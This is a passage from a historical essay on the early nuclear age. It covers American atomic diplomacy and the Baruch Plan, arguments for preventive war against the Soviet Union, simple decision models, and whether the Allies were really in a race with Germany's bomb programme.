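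The result was about as bad for Byrnes's theory as it could have been. He had the monopoly, let the Soviets know he had it in mind, and got nothing. It is less clear that the bomb made Moscow more stubborn. The published versions of Molotov's two telegrams don't mention it. Stalin may have ordered a concession withdrawn because he was determined not to look weak, but he also had ordinary reasons for keeping France and China out of treaties that would settle the future of Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet government had also been just as unyielding over Poland in the spring, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb.

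Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a bargaining tool, but he did not adopt Stimson's alternative. On 10 October he told Forrestal and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, that he would urge Truman to put off any negotiations on international control.

### Whether Truman dropped the bomb to impress Moscow

In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz extended the argument back to the bombing of Hiroshima. He argued that American leaders used the bomb largely to make the Soviet Union more manageable, above all in Eastern Europe. On his account, they knew by the summer of 1945 that Japan was close to defeat, and they had reason to think that Soviet entry into the war, together with a promise that the emperor could stay, would end it before the invasion planned for November. Truman delayed the Potsdam meeting until the test was due, and used the bomb without waiting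 to see what Soviet entry would do.

Barton Bernstein accepts much of the evidence but rejects the conclusion. He argues that Truman inherited from Roosevelt an assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it was ready. In his view, Truman's advisers did not search hard for alternatives because they saw little reason to avoid using it, and the likely effect on Moscow was a bonus that made them even less inclined to look. The Roosevelt–Churchill agreement of September 1944 gives this some support. The two men already had Japan in mind as the target when the quarrels over Eastern Europe were still at an early stage, although they wrote only that they "might perhaps" use the bomb after "mature consideration". Holloway also treats the effect on Moscow as a secondary motive, but one that confirmed Truman's decision.

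Plenty of evidence shows that Byrnes and Stimson considered the Soviet Union when they thought about the bomb. But Alperovitz has to show that Truman would have held it back if there had been no Soviet rival, and nothing in the record comes close to showing that. It is more plausible that Truman would have spent longer trying a warning or a change in the surrender terms if he had seen no advantage in ending the war quickly. The dispute matters less to the arms race than its intensity suggests, because Stalin acted on what he believed Truman's motive was.

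### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

A more serious difficulty for this case is that the Soviet programme predated the American conduct that supposedly provoked it. The State Defense Committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Another decree called for more uranium ore and more capacity to process it in mid-May 1945, a week after Germany surrendered and two months before the Trinity test. If Stalin was already pursuing a bomb, a more conciliatory American policy might have changed very little.

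The early Soviet effort was small, which counts against this. Ord puts it at about twenty scientists and thirty support staff in 1943. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival that year, but Stalin kept the programme small even though his spies had told him how seriously the Americans and British were taking the bomb. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, notes that Stalin and Beria began a full-scale programme only after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

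But Stalin learned from Hiroshima both that a bomb would work and that the United States was prepared to use it. The demonstration that Franck's committee proposed would also have shown him that a bomb worked, and under Bohr's plan he would have learned much of this earlier. Only the second lesson depended on how the Americans chose to behave. Stalin signed his decree three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum and Byrnes began negotiating in London, so nothing either man did that September can have started the crash programme. Wartime secrecy and the bombing itself may well have brought it forward, perhaps by a year or more. The later diplomacy could only have affected whether Stalin would agree to limit a programme already running.

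Holloway asks whether Stalin would have taken a softer line on Europe if the Americans had kept him better informed about the bomb. His spies were already informing him, so the Americans could have told him little that was new, though telling him would have shown that his allies were willing to be open. That might have mattered to him, but he distrusted even accurate reports from his own agents and could easily have taken an open offer for a trick.

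Soviet records opened since the late 1980s have settled much of the chronology, including who ran the programme and what Stalin told Molotov to do in London. They reveal much less about his motives. The August decree assigns tasks without giving reasons, and Holloway called his own reconstruction of Stalin's nuclear policy "inevitably incomplete and provisional", a line Conquest quotes in *The Project*. No document can show how Stalin would have answered Bohr's offer or Stimson's, because nobody made him either offer.

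The Soviet scientists left more of a record. In his Carnegie Council talk, Gordin said he found no moral hand-wringing in their recollections. They thought the Americans had already settled whether anyone should build a bomb, and had then used it on a country that had none. They had lived through the destruction of most of their major cities and were afraid it would happen again. They wrote these recollections after Stalin's death in 1953, by which time deterrence was the respectable reason for having worked on his bomb. Still, the recollections are good evidence that American use of the weapon made the work easier to justify, even if Stalin ordered it.

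## Two proposals for using the monopoly before it ended

Hardly anyone in Washington expected the monopoly to be permanent. Bush and Conant gave it three or four years, while Groves thought it might last twenty. Americans proposed two ways of exchanging this temporary advantage for something lasting. The United States could give up the bomb in return for a system that kept everyone else from building one, or it could use the bomb, as a threat or in a war, to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Scientists tended to favour the first proposal and some generals the second, but the two overlapped, because several of the people who wanted to threaten Stalin hoped to make him accept international control.

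### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, what safeguards the United States should seek at the United Nations. The committee, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves, gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were company executives. In March Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published their findings as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, soon better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

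The consultants began by looking for a workable system of inspection. Every country would be free to develop atomic energy, but would promise not to make bombs and would admit inspectors to check. However, most of the work needed to produce atomic power was the same as the work needed to make a bomb. A country that had honestly prepared to produce power would be well on the way to a bomb, and only its own promise would keep it from making one.

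Inspectors would therefore have to follow the uranium through every stage, from the mine onwards. A single gaseous diffusion plant, one type of plant for separating uranium-235, would need about 300 inspectors to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, probably including students, and the consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. The work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and less able ones would miss things. Inspectors would also struggle to find a factory that used a process they didn't know about.

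The consultants worried most that, as long as governments owned the plants, each would suspect its neighbours of preparing to cheat, and that this suspicion would give it a reason to start cheating too. Even perfect inspectors could not have removed that suspicion.

### An owner instead of a policeman

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the mines, refine the uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research and licensed power stations running on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or made useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that no such treatment exists.

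The scheme was more practical than it sounds, for two reasons. First, uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process, so whoever controlled all the uranium would control every route to a bomb. Second, the Authority's monopoly would make inspection much simpler. Inspectors would not have to work out what a national separation plant was for, because any such plant would be a violation.

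The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed, each government could seize the plants on its own soil, and none would start far ahead of the others. The plan would therefore have replaced the American monopoly with a situation in which several powers could still make a bomb, but each would need some months to do so and the others could see if it began.

The consultants gave Americans a good reason to give up a winning position. The monopoly was going to end anyway, and in a world of many atomic powers the United States would be worse placed than most, because the bomb favoured surprise attack and American political institutions made the country reluctant to strike first. Acheson's committee estimated that the United States would have to give up fairly little at the start. The information needed merely to discuss the plan might save up to a year for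 a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The United States would disclose the secrets of bomb design last. The committee said the country would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but left open when.

### What Baruch changed

Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and did not want to be, as he put it, a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. He presented his own version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

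Baruch kept the Authority but let private and state owners continue mining under supervision. His larger changes concerned enforcement. In the speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work. He also wanted to suspend the veto in atomic matters. The United Nations Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action against itself or its friends. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

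The audience was warm, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made the more damaging criticism that the clause was useless. If a great power broke the treaty and began making bombs, the other powers would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and they could choose either course with or without a veto at the United Nations. They were right. Baruch spent much of the negotiation defending a clause that added almost nothing to American security and that Stalin, who was badly outnumbered at the United Nations, was bound to reject.

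### Who had to go first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a much simpler proposal. Governments would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws. According to OSTI's *International Control*, they would wait until the ban was in force to consider how to make sure everyone obeyed it. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

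Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only when the system of control was working. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be free to keep making bombs in the meantime.

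Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as bad for Washington. The United States would have destroyed its stockpile with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union had an atomic programme, which it did.

Dividing the exchange into smaller steps would have helped less than one might expect, because the United States could reverse its concessions more easily than the Soviet Union could. The United States could give up its bombs a few at a time and make more if the agreement collapsed, but the Soviet Union could not make the location of a mine or reactor secret again once foreign inspectors had seen it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have stopped the process after the survey and lost very little.

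In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a more flexible plan, in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. Byrnes left key passages on the stages out of the version he presented in Moscow that month and had to restore them after Truman objected. The United Nations resolution that set up the commission in January called for separate stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted the principle of stages before anyone had settled what they would be.

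At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the abstentions were enough to defeat the plan, because it still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued, and in June 1947 Gromyko produced another plan, which Time described as "cut from old cloth". Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, records that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the discussions ended in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

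### Whether Stalin would have accepted any version

Most historians think Stalin would not have agreed to international control of atomic weapons. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and he never slowed it for the negotiations. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

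Stalin's cables to Molotov from the autumn of 1946 show him agreeing to propose permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he could use his veto. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov suggested the inspection bodies on 7 November, and Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted a reasonable-looking alternative that would deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Skobel'tsyn's warning supports this conclusion because it concerned how the Soviet position looked.

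*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) attributes another view to Boudreaux and colleagues, that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If that was the main reason, a fairer plan might have done better, but Stalin was never offered one. Stimson's idea of an early halt to bomb-making did not become an American offer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. The plan's failure is therefore rather weak evidence about how Stalin would have responded to a better one.

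Zaidi and Dafoe are pessimistic mainly because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened up a closed society and exposed its atomic plants to attack, regardless of Baruch's mistakes. They think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a rough equality between the two powers in both atomic and conventional arms. Their argument is persuasive for the full Authority, with its international mines and foreign managers. It applies less to a simple freeze on bomb-making, which would have required much less access but also given Washington much less assurance. Stalin would probably have rejected a freeze too, but by sincerely offering one the United States would have lost, at most, a small part of a lead that was already shrinking.

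The Soviet fear that inspectors would draw up a target list had some basis. American war planners knew very little about where the Soviet atomic plants were, and some prominent Americans were publicly arguing for an attack on them.

### The advocates of an ultimatum or a war

Groves made an early version of the argument in a memorandum of 2 January 1946 on the future of the Army. He wrote that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not allow any country to have atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally in which they had absolute confidence. If any other country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves doubted that his country was that realistic, and said that an enforceable world agreement would be an acceptable alternative. Ten weeks later he signed the letter recommending the Acheson–Lilienthal report as a basis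 for discussion.

The most surprising advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. In October 1945 he wrote that a war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join an international confederation that controlled the bomb. In a letter of May 1948 he said he did not expect the Russians to yield without a war, though he hoped he was wrong. At Westminster School that November, according to press reports, he described three possible outcomes if Soviet policy did not change: a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. Zaidi and Dafoe quote an audience member who remembered him concluding that America should attack before it was too late. The surviving record suggests that Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war rather than simply attack it. He wanted an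 ultimatum that might succeed without a war, and he was prepared to go to war if it failed.

The military analyst George Fielding Eliot similarly proposed in *If Russia Strikes* (1949) that the United States bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist turned fierce anti-communist, recommended subversion in 1947, followed by air strikes if that failed. Zaidi and Dafoe also name the Air Force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

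Some of the bluntest statements in favor of preventive war came after the Soviet Union had the bomb. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb and founded game theory, wanted to attack at once. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly called for Americans to be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could break up the Soviet Union's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. The White House disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries.

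Russell made the best argument for using the monopoly. If two hostile powers with atomic bombs were bound to fight eventually, and if that war would be far worse than one fought while only one side had the bomb, then the humane course was to force a confrontation early. In 1948 it was not foolish to think that a great-power rivalry would end in war, since the last two had. But the argument depends on war being close to certain. Someone who thought the chance of a later war was one in five would be accepting a terrible war now to avoid a worse one that would probably never happen. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought that war, and von Neumann and Russell had no good way of knowing whether they would.

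The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that such thinking extended beyond a few eccentrics. *A "Wasting Asset"* (*International Security*, winter 1988–89) argues that American officials saw their nuclear advantage as losing value every year, and that this affected policy well beyond the question of preventive war. They were cautious about widening the war in Korea in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and became readier to take risks once rearmament had improved their position, an improvement they knew would not last. The article covers 1949 to 1954, so most of it concerns a period when the United States still had nuclear superiority but no longer a monopoly. It is much better evidence that the fear of losing a lead influenced policy than that Washington came near to attacking between 1945 and 1949.

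### When a declining power should fight

A government might start a preventive war even if it doesn't believe war is inevitable. The political scientist James Fearon gave one reason in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is wasteful, two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. But a rising power cannot bind itself to keep a generous bargain once it is stronger. The declining power knows this, and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

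Fearon's model has an unlimited number of periods and a single cost of war. The logic is easier to follow with two periods and a separate cost for each, which also suits a rival that is about to acquire the bomb. The declining power, here the United States, does better by fighting now than by accepting any bargain on offer if

δ(p₁ − p₂ + c₂) > (1 − p₁) + c₁

The symbols mean the following:

- The thing in dispute, such as political control of Europe, is worth 1 in each period.
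- p₁ is the American chance of winning a war in the first period, during the monopoly, and p₂ is the chance in the second, after it has ended.
- c₁ and c₂ are what a war would cost the United States in each period, measured on the same scale.
- δ is the weight the United States gives to the second period compared with the first.

The winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize in both periods, so fighting now is worth p₁(1 + δ) − c₁. If the United States waits, the Soviet Union can concede at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second it will concede only what the United States could gain by fighting then, which is p₂ − c₂. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(p₂ − c₂). Setting the value of fighting now greater than this limit and rearranging gives the condition above.

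Suppose that p₂ is 0.5, c₁ is 0.2, c₂ is 0.4 and δ is 0.9. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.09. If the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.2, or 1.51, so it should fight. If its chance is 60 per cent, fighting is worth 0.6 × 1.9 − 0.2, or 0.94, so it should wait. With these numbers, fighting is better than waiting when the chance of winning now is above about 68 per cent.

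The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the advocates of war had to prove. They had to show that the United States had a very good chance of winning now, as well as that the Soviet Union would be stronger later. Winning meant forcing the Soviet government to give way, which is much harder than destroying cities. But the test is strict, because it assumes that Stalin would have temporarily conceded everything to avoid a war. If he would have conceded less, war would have been worthwhile at lower odds of winning.

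An international Authority that worked would have removed the fear of a Soviet bomb and, with it, the reason Fearon gives for fighting early. But the Baruch Plan ran into the same difficulty that makes preventive war tempting, because neither government could be sure that the other would keep its promises. The United States might refuse to hand over its bombs in the last stage, and if it did hand them over, the Soviet Union might then stop admitting inspectors.

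### Why Washington declined

For most of the monopoly, the United States was unlikely to win a war quickly. It had few bombs and was slow to assemble and deliver them, and the Harmon Report doubted that even the full planned offensive would bring a surrender. Bombing only the Soviet atomic plants would have required fewer bombs, but the plants were dispersed and planners struggled to choose targets.

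An attack would also have given the Red Army a reason to march west. Zaidi and Dafoe think even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, in which Soviet forces occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They suggest millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or millions among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American combat deaths, though they admit they have no clear source for these figures. If the proportions are even roughly right, the United States would have started a war that killed far more of its allies' people than its own. A government trying to build an alliance with those countries could not have ignored their losses, as a calculation like Fearon's can by counting only American ones.

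Nor did officials in Washington feel much urgency. One war plan, Pincher, assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. So the United States never had both the means and the motive for an attack at the same time. In 1946, alarm about Soviet intentions was growing fast, but there were too few bombs for an effective attack. By the summer of 1949 there were many more, but few officials believed that a Soviet test was close. Better intelligence might therefore have made preventive war more likely.

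Most officials also believed they had a better use for the time. In 1947 Forrestal called the period before any other power could attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". He was thinking of economic recovery in Europe. The American military broadly agreed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war. Bombing it was unnecessary if alliances and economic aid could contain it.

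Preventive war also raised objections of principle. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but it could hardly debate a surprise attack in advance without giving away the surprise. The alternative was for a president to start the largest war in history on his own authority. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, write that by 1949 Americans saw the bomb as especially suited to aggressors and unprovoked attacks, and so at odds with their constitutional and military practice. The public had also just insisted on bringing the army home. Support for preventive war grew noticeably only in 1950, after the Soviet test. *Newsweek* reported that February that some members of Congress had begun to speculate about what had been "an almost forbidden subject".

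The fullest official answer came two months later in NSC-68, the policy paper of 14 April 1950 that Paul Nitze of the State Department and a small group of officials wrote for Truman. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack, and they considered going to war soon as one of four possible policies.

NSC 68 began with a military reason for rejecting preventive war. The United States could strike a powerful blow, but bombing alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow and wreck the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States was trying to protect.

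They then argued that victory would be of doubtful value. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people in other countries would doubt that the war was just, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation, and the United States would need their cooperation to build a decent order after the war. The argument was practical as well as moral, since a country may not be able to keep what it has won if its friends consider its method criminal.

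NSC-68 accepted striking first if the attack was clearly a response to a blow already on its way or about to fall, and it called for American forces to be ready to hit before that blow landed if they could. This is pre-emption, which depends on evidence of an imminent attack, whereas preventive war requires only a forecast that the balance of power will get worse. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, since a frightened government will find signs of an attack more easily than a calm one.

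The same paper dismissed international control for the foreseeable future, arguing that an effective agreement was impossible until Soviet policy changed drastically. It recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength to bring about that change.

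## Whether there was a race with Germany

NSC-68 rested on a forecast of what the Soviet Union would be able to do by 1954. The Manhattan Project had begun with a similar forecast about Germany, which proved wrong. Germany never attempted an industrial bomb project and ended the war without a working reactor. But the Americans and British did not know what German laboratories were doing, and in the early years they had good reasons to expect the worst.

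### What the Allies had to go on

Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had taken over in Czechoslovakia. It also mentioned that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist whose father was a senior official in the German Foreign Office, belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. Roosevelt supposedly replied that the point was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up" (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*).

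In the spring of 1940 Germany occupied Belgium, where a mining company held uranium from the Congo, and Norway, which had the world's only large heavy-water plant. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and is useful for running a reactor. The New York Review of Books lists German interest in heavy water as one of the Allies' good reasons for worry.

That March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, had worked out in only a few days that a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 could explode. Their memorandum led to the MAUD committee. The two men had studied under many of the same teachers as the physicists in Germany, so it was natural to suppose that somebody there had done the same calculation. Frisch and Peierls thought the best answer to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one in return.

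Germany also had a head start. Two groups of scientists separately alerted their government to fission in April 1939, and the Army Ordnance Office took over the work when war broke out. It held its first conference on 16 September, five weeks before Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met.

### What Germany was doing

The German scientists, known as the Uranium Club, worked mainly on a reactor. Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if something slows the neutrons down, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. The substance that slows them, called a moderator, must not absorb too many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water. The Americans built their first reactors with graphite, and the Germans chose heavy water.

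Many accounts blame that choice on a botched experiment, but Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found that the experiment led to the right decision. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how readily Siemens graphite absorbed neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable. Heisenberg later said that Bothe had let air get between the blocks, and Reed still called the result an error in 2020. Park, Herzele and Koeth simulated the experiment with modern data and found that the air gaps made no noticeable difference. Bothe's figure was about 20 per cent too high because he used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as did the American team under the physicist Enrico Fermi.

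The real problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The Siemens graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million, compared with 1.4 in the best graphite Fermi obtained in 1942. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too, until they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania to make it from. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry badly needed coke of any kind. So even a perfect measurement would not have given Germany a graphite reactor. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) also concludes that choosing heavy water was correct.

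Choosing heavy water made the Germans dependent on a plant in Norway that at first produced only 10 kilograms a month. The chemist Paul Harteck developed a process that eventually raised output to 180, but Allied commandos and bombers repeatedly interrupted the supply. Germany had about a tonne and a half for its last reactor experiment, while the first American heavy-water reactor, which started in May 1944, used more than six tonnes.

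The Germans also arranged their uranium badly. Heisenberg's group in Berlin stacked it in layers of plates, while a rival group under the Army physicist Kurt Diebner got better results by spreading cubes through the moderator. Heisenberg's group kept using plates through 1944 and switched to cubes only for its final attempt.

Germany's decision not to build a bomb came in stages. In December 1941, with the German army in trouble outside Moscow, Army Ordnance announced that uranium research could continue only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. The Army then handed most of the work back to the civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* reports that the scientists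 expected isotope separation to take at least five years. Speer approved a bunker for a reactor and backed the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, compared with about 10 million for the whole uranium project.

The last German reactor, built from 664 uranium cubes hanging in heavy water, stood in a wine cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, in the spring of 1945. According to a later computer analysis that Reed cites, it could not have sustained a chain reaction, because each round of fissions would have caused only about 85 per cent as many in the next. The reactor would have had to be about 50 per cent larger to work. Fermi's team had achieved a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942, so Germany was well over two years behind.

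Germany was even further from a bomb. Heisenberg described a uranium explosive in half a page of a 42-page report, and the device he described was essentially a reactor running out of control. The Army's review of February 1942 praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but nobody in the project had done any serious work on it. The historian Mark Walker argues that the scientists were trying, in the sense that they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody even attempted the calculation that Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. On the bomb itself, their argument is stronger than Walker's. But the omission may not have been deliberate, since Ord recounts that the Americans also overlooked this type of bomb until the British told them about it.

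### How the Allies found out

Some of the evidence about Germany's programme was in published journals. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people a bomb project could hardly have spared. Peierls went through the German journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs, who was secretly working for the Soviet Union, found little in the latest papers to alarm them.

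In March 1944, Oppenheimer saw another clue in a paper by two of Heisenberg's co-workers, who seemed not to know a point essential to the American project. He warned that they might be feigning ignorance. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the open German literature systematically.

The Americans did little spying on the German bomb project. Groves set up a serious intelligence effort only in 1943, when his plants were already under construction. It included Alsos, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who led the scientists from 1944, knew many of the Germans personally. His superiors told him little about the American project so that he could question prisoners without revealing its secrets.

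Alsos reached Strasbourg in late November 1944 and raided the office of von Weizsäcker, the physicist Einstein's letter had mentioned five years earlier. Goudsmit concluded from the letters and files there that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Alsos later captured the main laboratories and scientists and found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, heard from a British colleague late in 1944 that there was no German bomb project to deter. He resigned, and writers usually describe him as the only scientist who left for that reason. Officials pressed him to keep his reason to himself. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that some colleagues had stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan.

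### Whether the race was an illusion

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that the United States raced Germany to build the bomb when Germany was not racing, and that it made the same mistake during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. There was no German bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter, but the project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. They think better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project and delayed these weapons.

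Belfield and Ruhl also say that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. This concedes much of the usual reply, that a decision should be judged on the evidence available when it was made. Even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bombs could justify a large effort to guard against it. Einstein, whom Belfield and Ruhl cite among those who regretted their part, made a similar excuse. According to the chemist Linus Pauling, he called signing the letter his one great mistake but said the danger of a German bomb was some justification.

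A simple expected-value calculation shows what the insurance argument depends on. Starting the project is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C + H

The symbols mean the following:

- p is the chance that Germany will get a bomb during the war.
- q is the chance that having an American bomb will prevent the harm a German one would do.
- L is the size of that harm.
- C is the cost of the project.
- H is the harm from bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

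If we measure C, L and H in days of American war spending, C is 9 by Ord's estimate. The other numbers are invented for illustration. If a German bomb would do as much harm as another year of war, L is 365. If q is 0.5 and H is zero, the project is worthwhile when p is above about 5 per cent. If a German bomb would do ten times as much harm, p need only be above about 0.5 per cent. But if L is 365 and H is 90, p has to be above about 54 per cent.

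In 1942 a reasonable person could easily have put the chance of a German bomb above 5 per cent. The insurance argument is therefore strong if the only cost is money. It is much weaker if bringing on the nuclear age earlier was a serious harm in itself, and Belfield and Ruhl's case depends mainly on that harm. People could have foreseen it at the time, since Szilard had worried about the military uses of a chain reaction since 1933.

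The American bomb was ready in July 1945, so a German bomb in 1944 would have come first, and the United States could not have responded with its own until much later. The Manhattan Project was useful insurance against a slow German project in a long war, but it offered little protection against a fast one. Nobody in 1942 knew how long either project would take or when the war would end.

Better intelligence might have helped, but it would have had to arrive quickly. Speer met Heisenberg in June 1942, and the United States fully committed to the bomb that September. A well-placed spy could have reported the German decision during those three months, but could not have guaranteed that Germany would never reverse it.

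### Starting and continuing

By December 1944 the calculation had changed. Suppose the chance of a German bomb had fallen to 0.1 per cent and finishing the American one would cost as much as three more days of war spending. With L at 365 and q at 0.5, the expected benefit would be 0.18 days. These numbers are also invented, but after Strasbourg it is hard to find plausible ones that would justify finishing the bomb because of Germany.

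Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project was so large and costly that stopping it was out of the question, and that the war in the Pacific was still going on. Money already spent is not a good reason to spend more, but a nearly finished project costs less to complete, so a smaller benefit can justify finishing it. The first reactor at Hanford had started in September 1944, the same month Roosevelt and Churchill discussed using the bomb on Japan. Anyone defending the decision to continue has to show that the bomb was worth having against Japan, or for dealing with the Soviet Union after the war, because the fear of a German bomb that justified starting the project does not justify continuing it.

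### What Germany would have needed to be first

Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb. The American enrichment plants in Tennessee cost about $1.2 billion, 1.5 times as much as the whole V-2 programme at the 1940 exchange rate. They were also enormous, and Allied bombers could hardly have missed plants that size in Germany.

A plutonium bomb was less clearly out of Germany's reach. Hanford cost about $390 million, roughly half as much as the V-2. German physicists could learn of the element from an American journal in June 1940. To affect the war, Germany would have needed several bombs by the Normandy landings in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. Popp and colleagues therefore think Germany would have had to start by about the middle of 1940, and that success would have been very unlikely even then.

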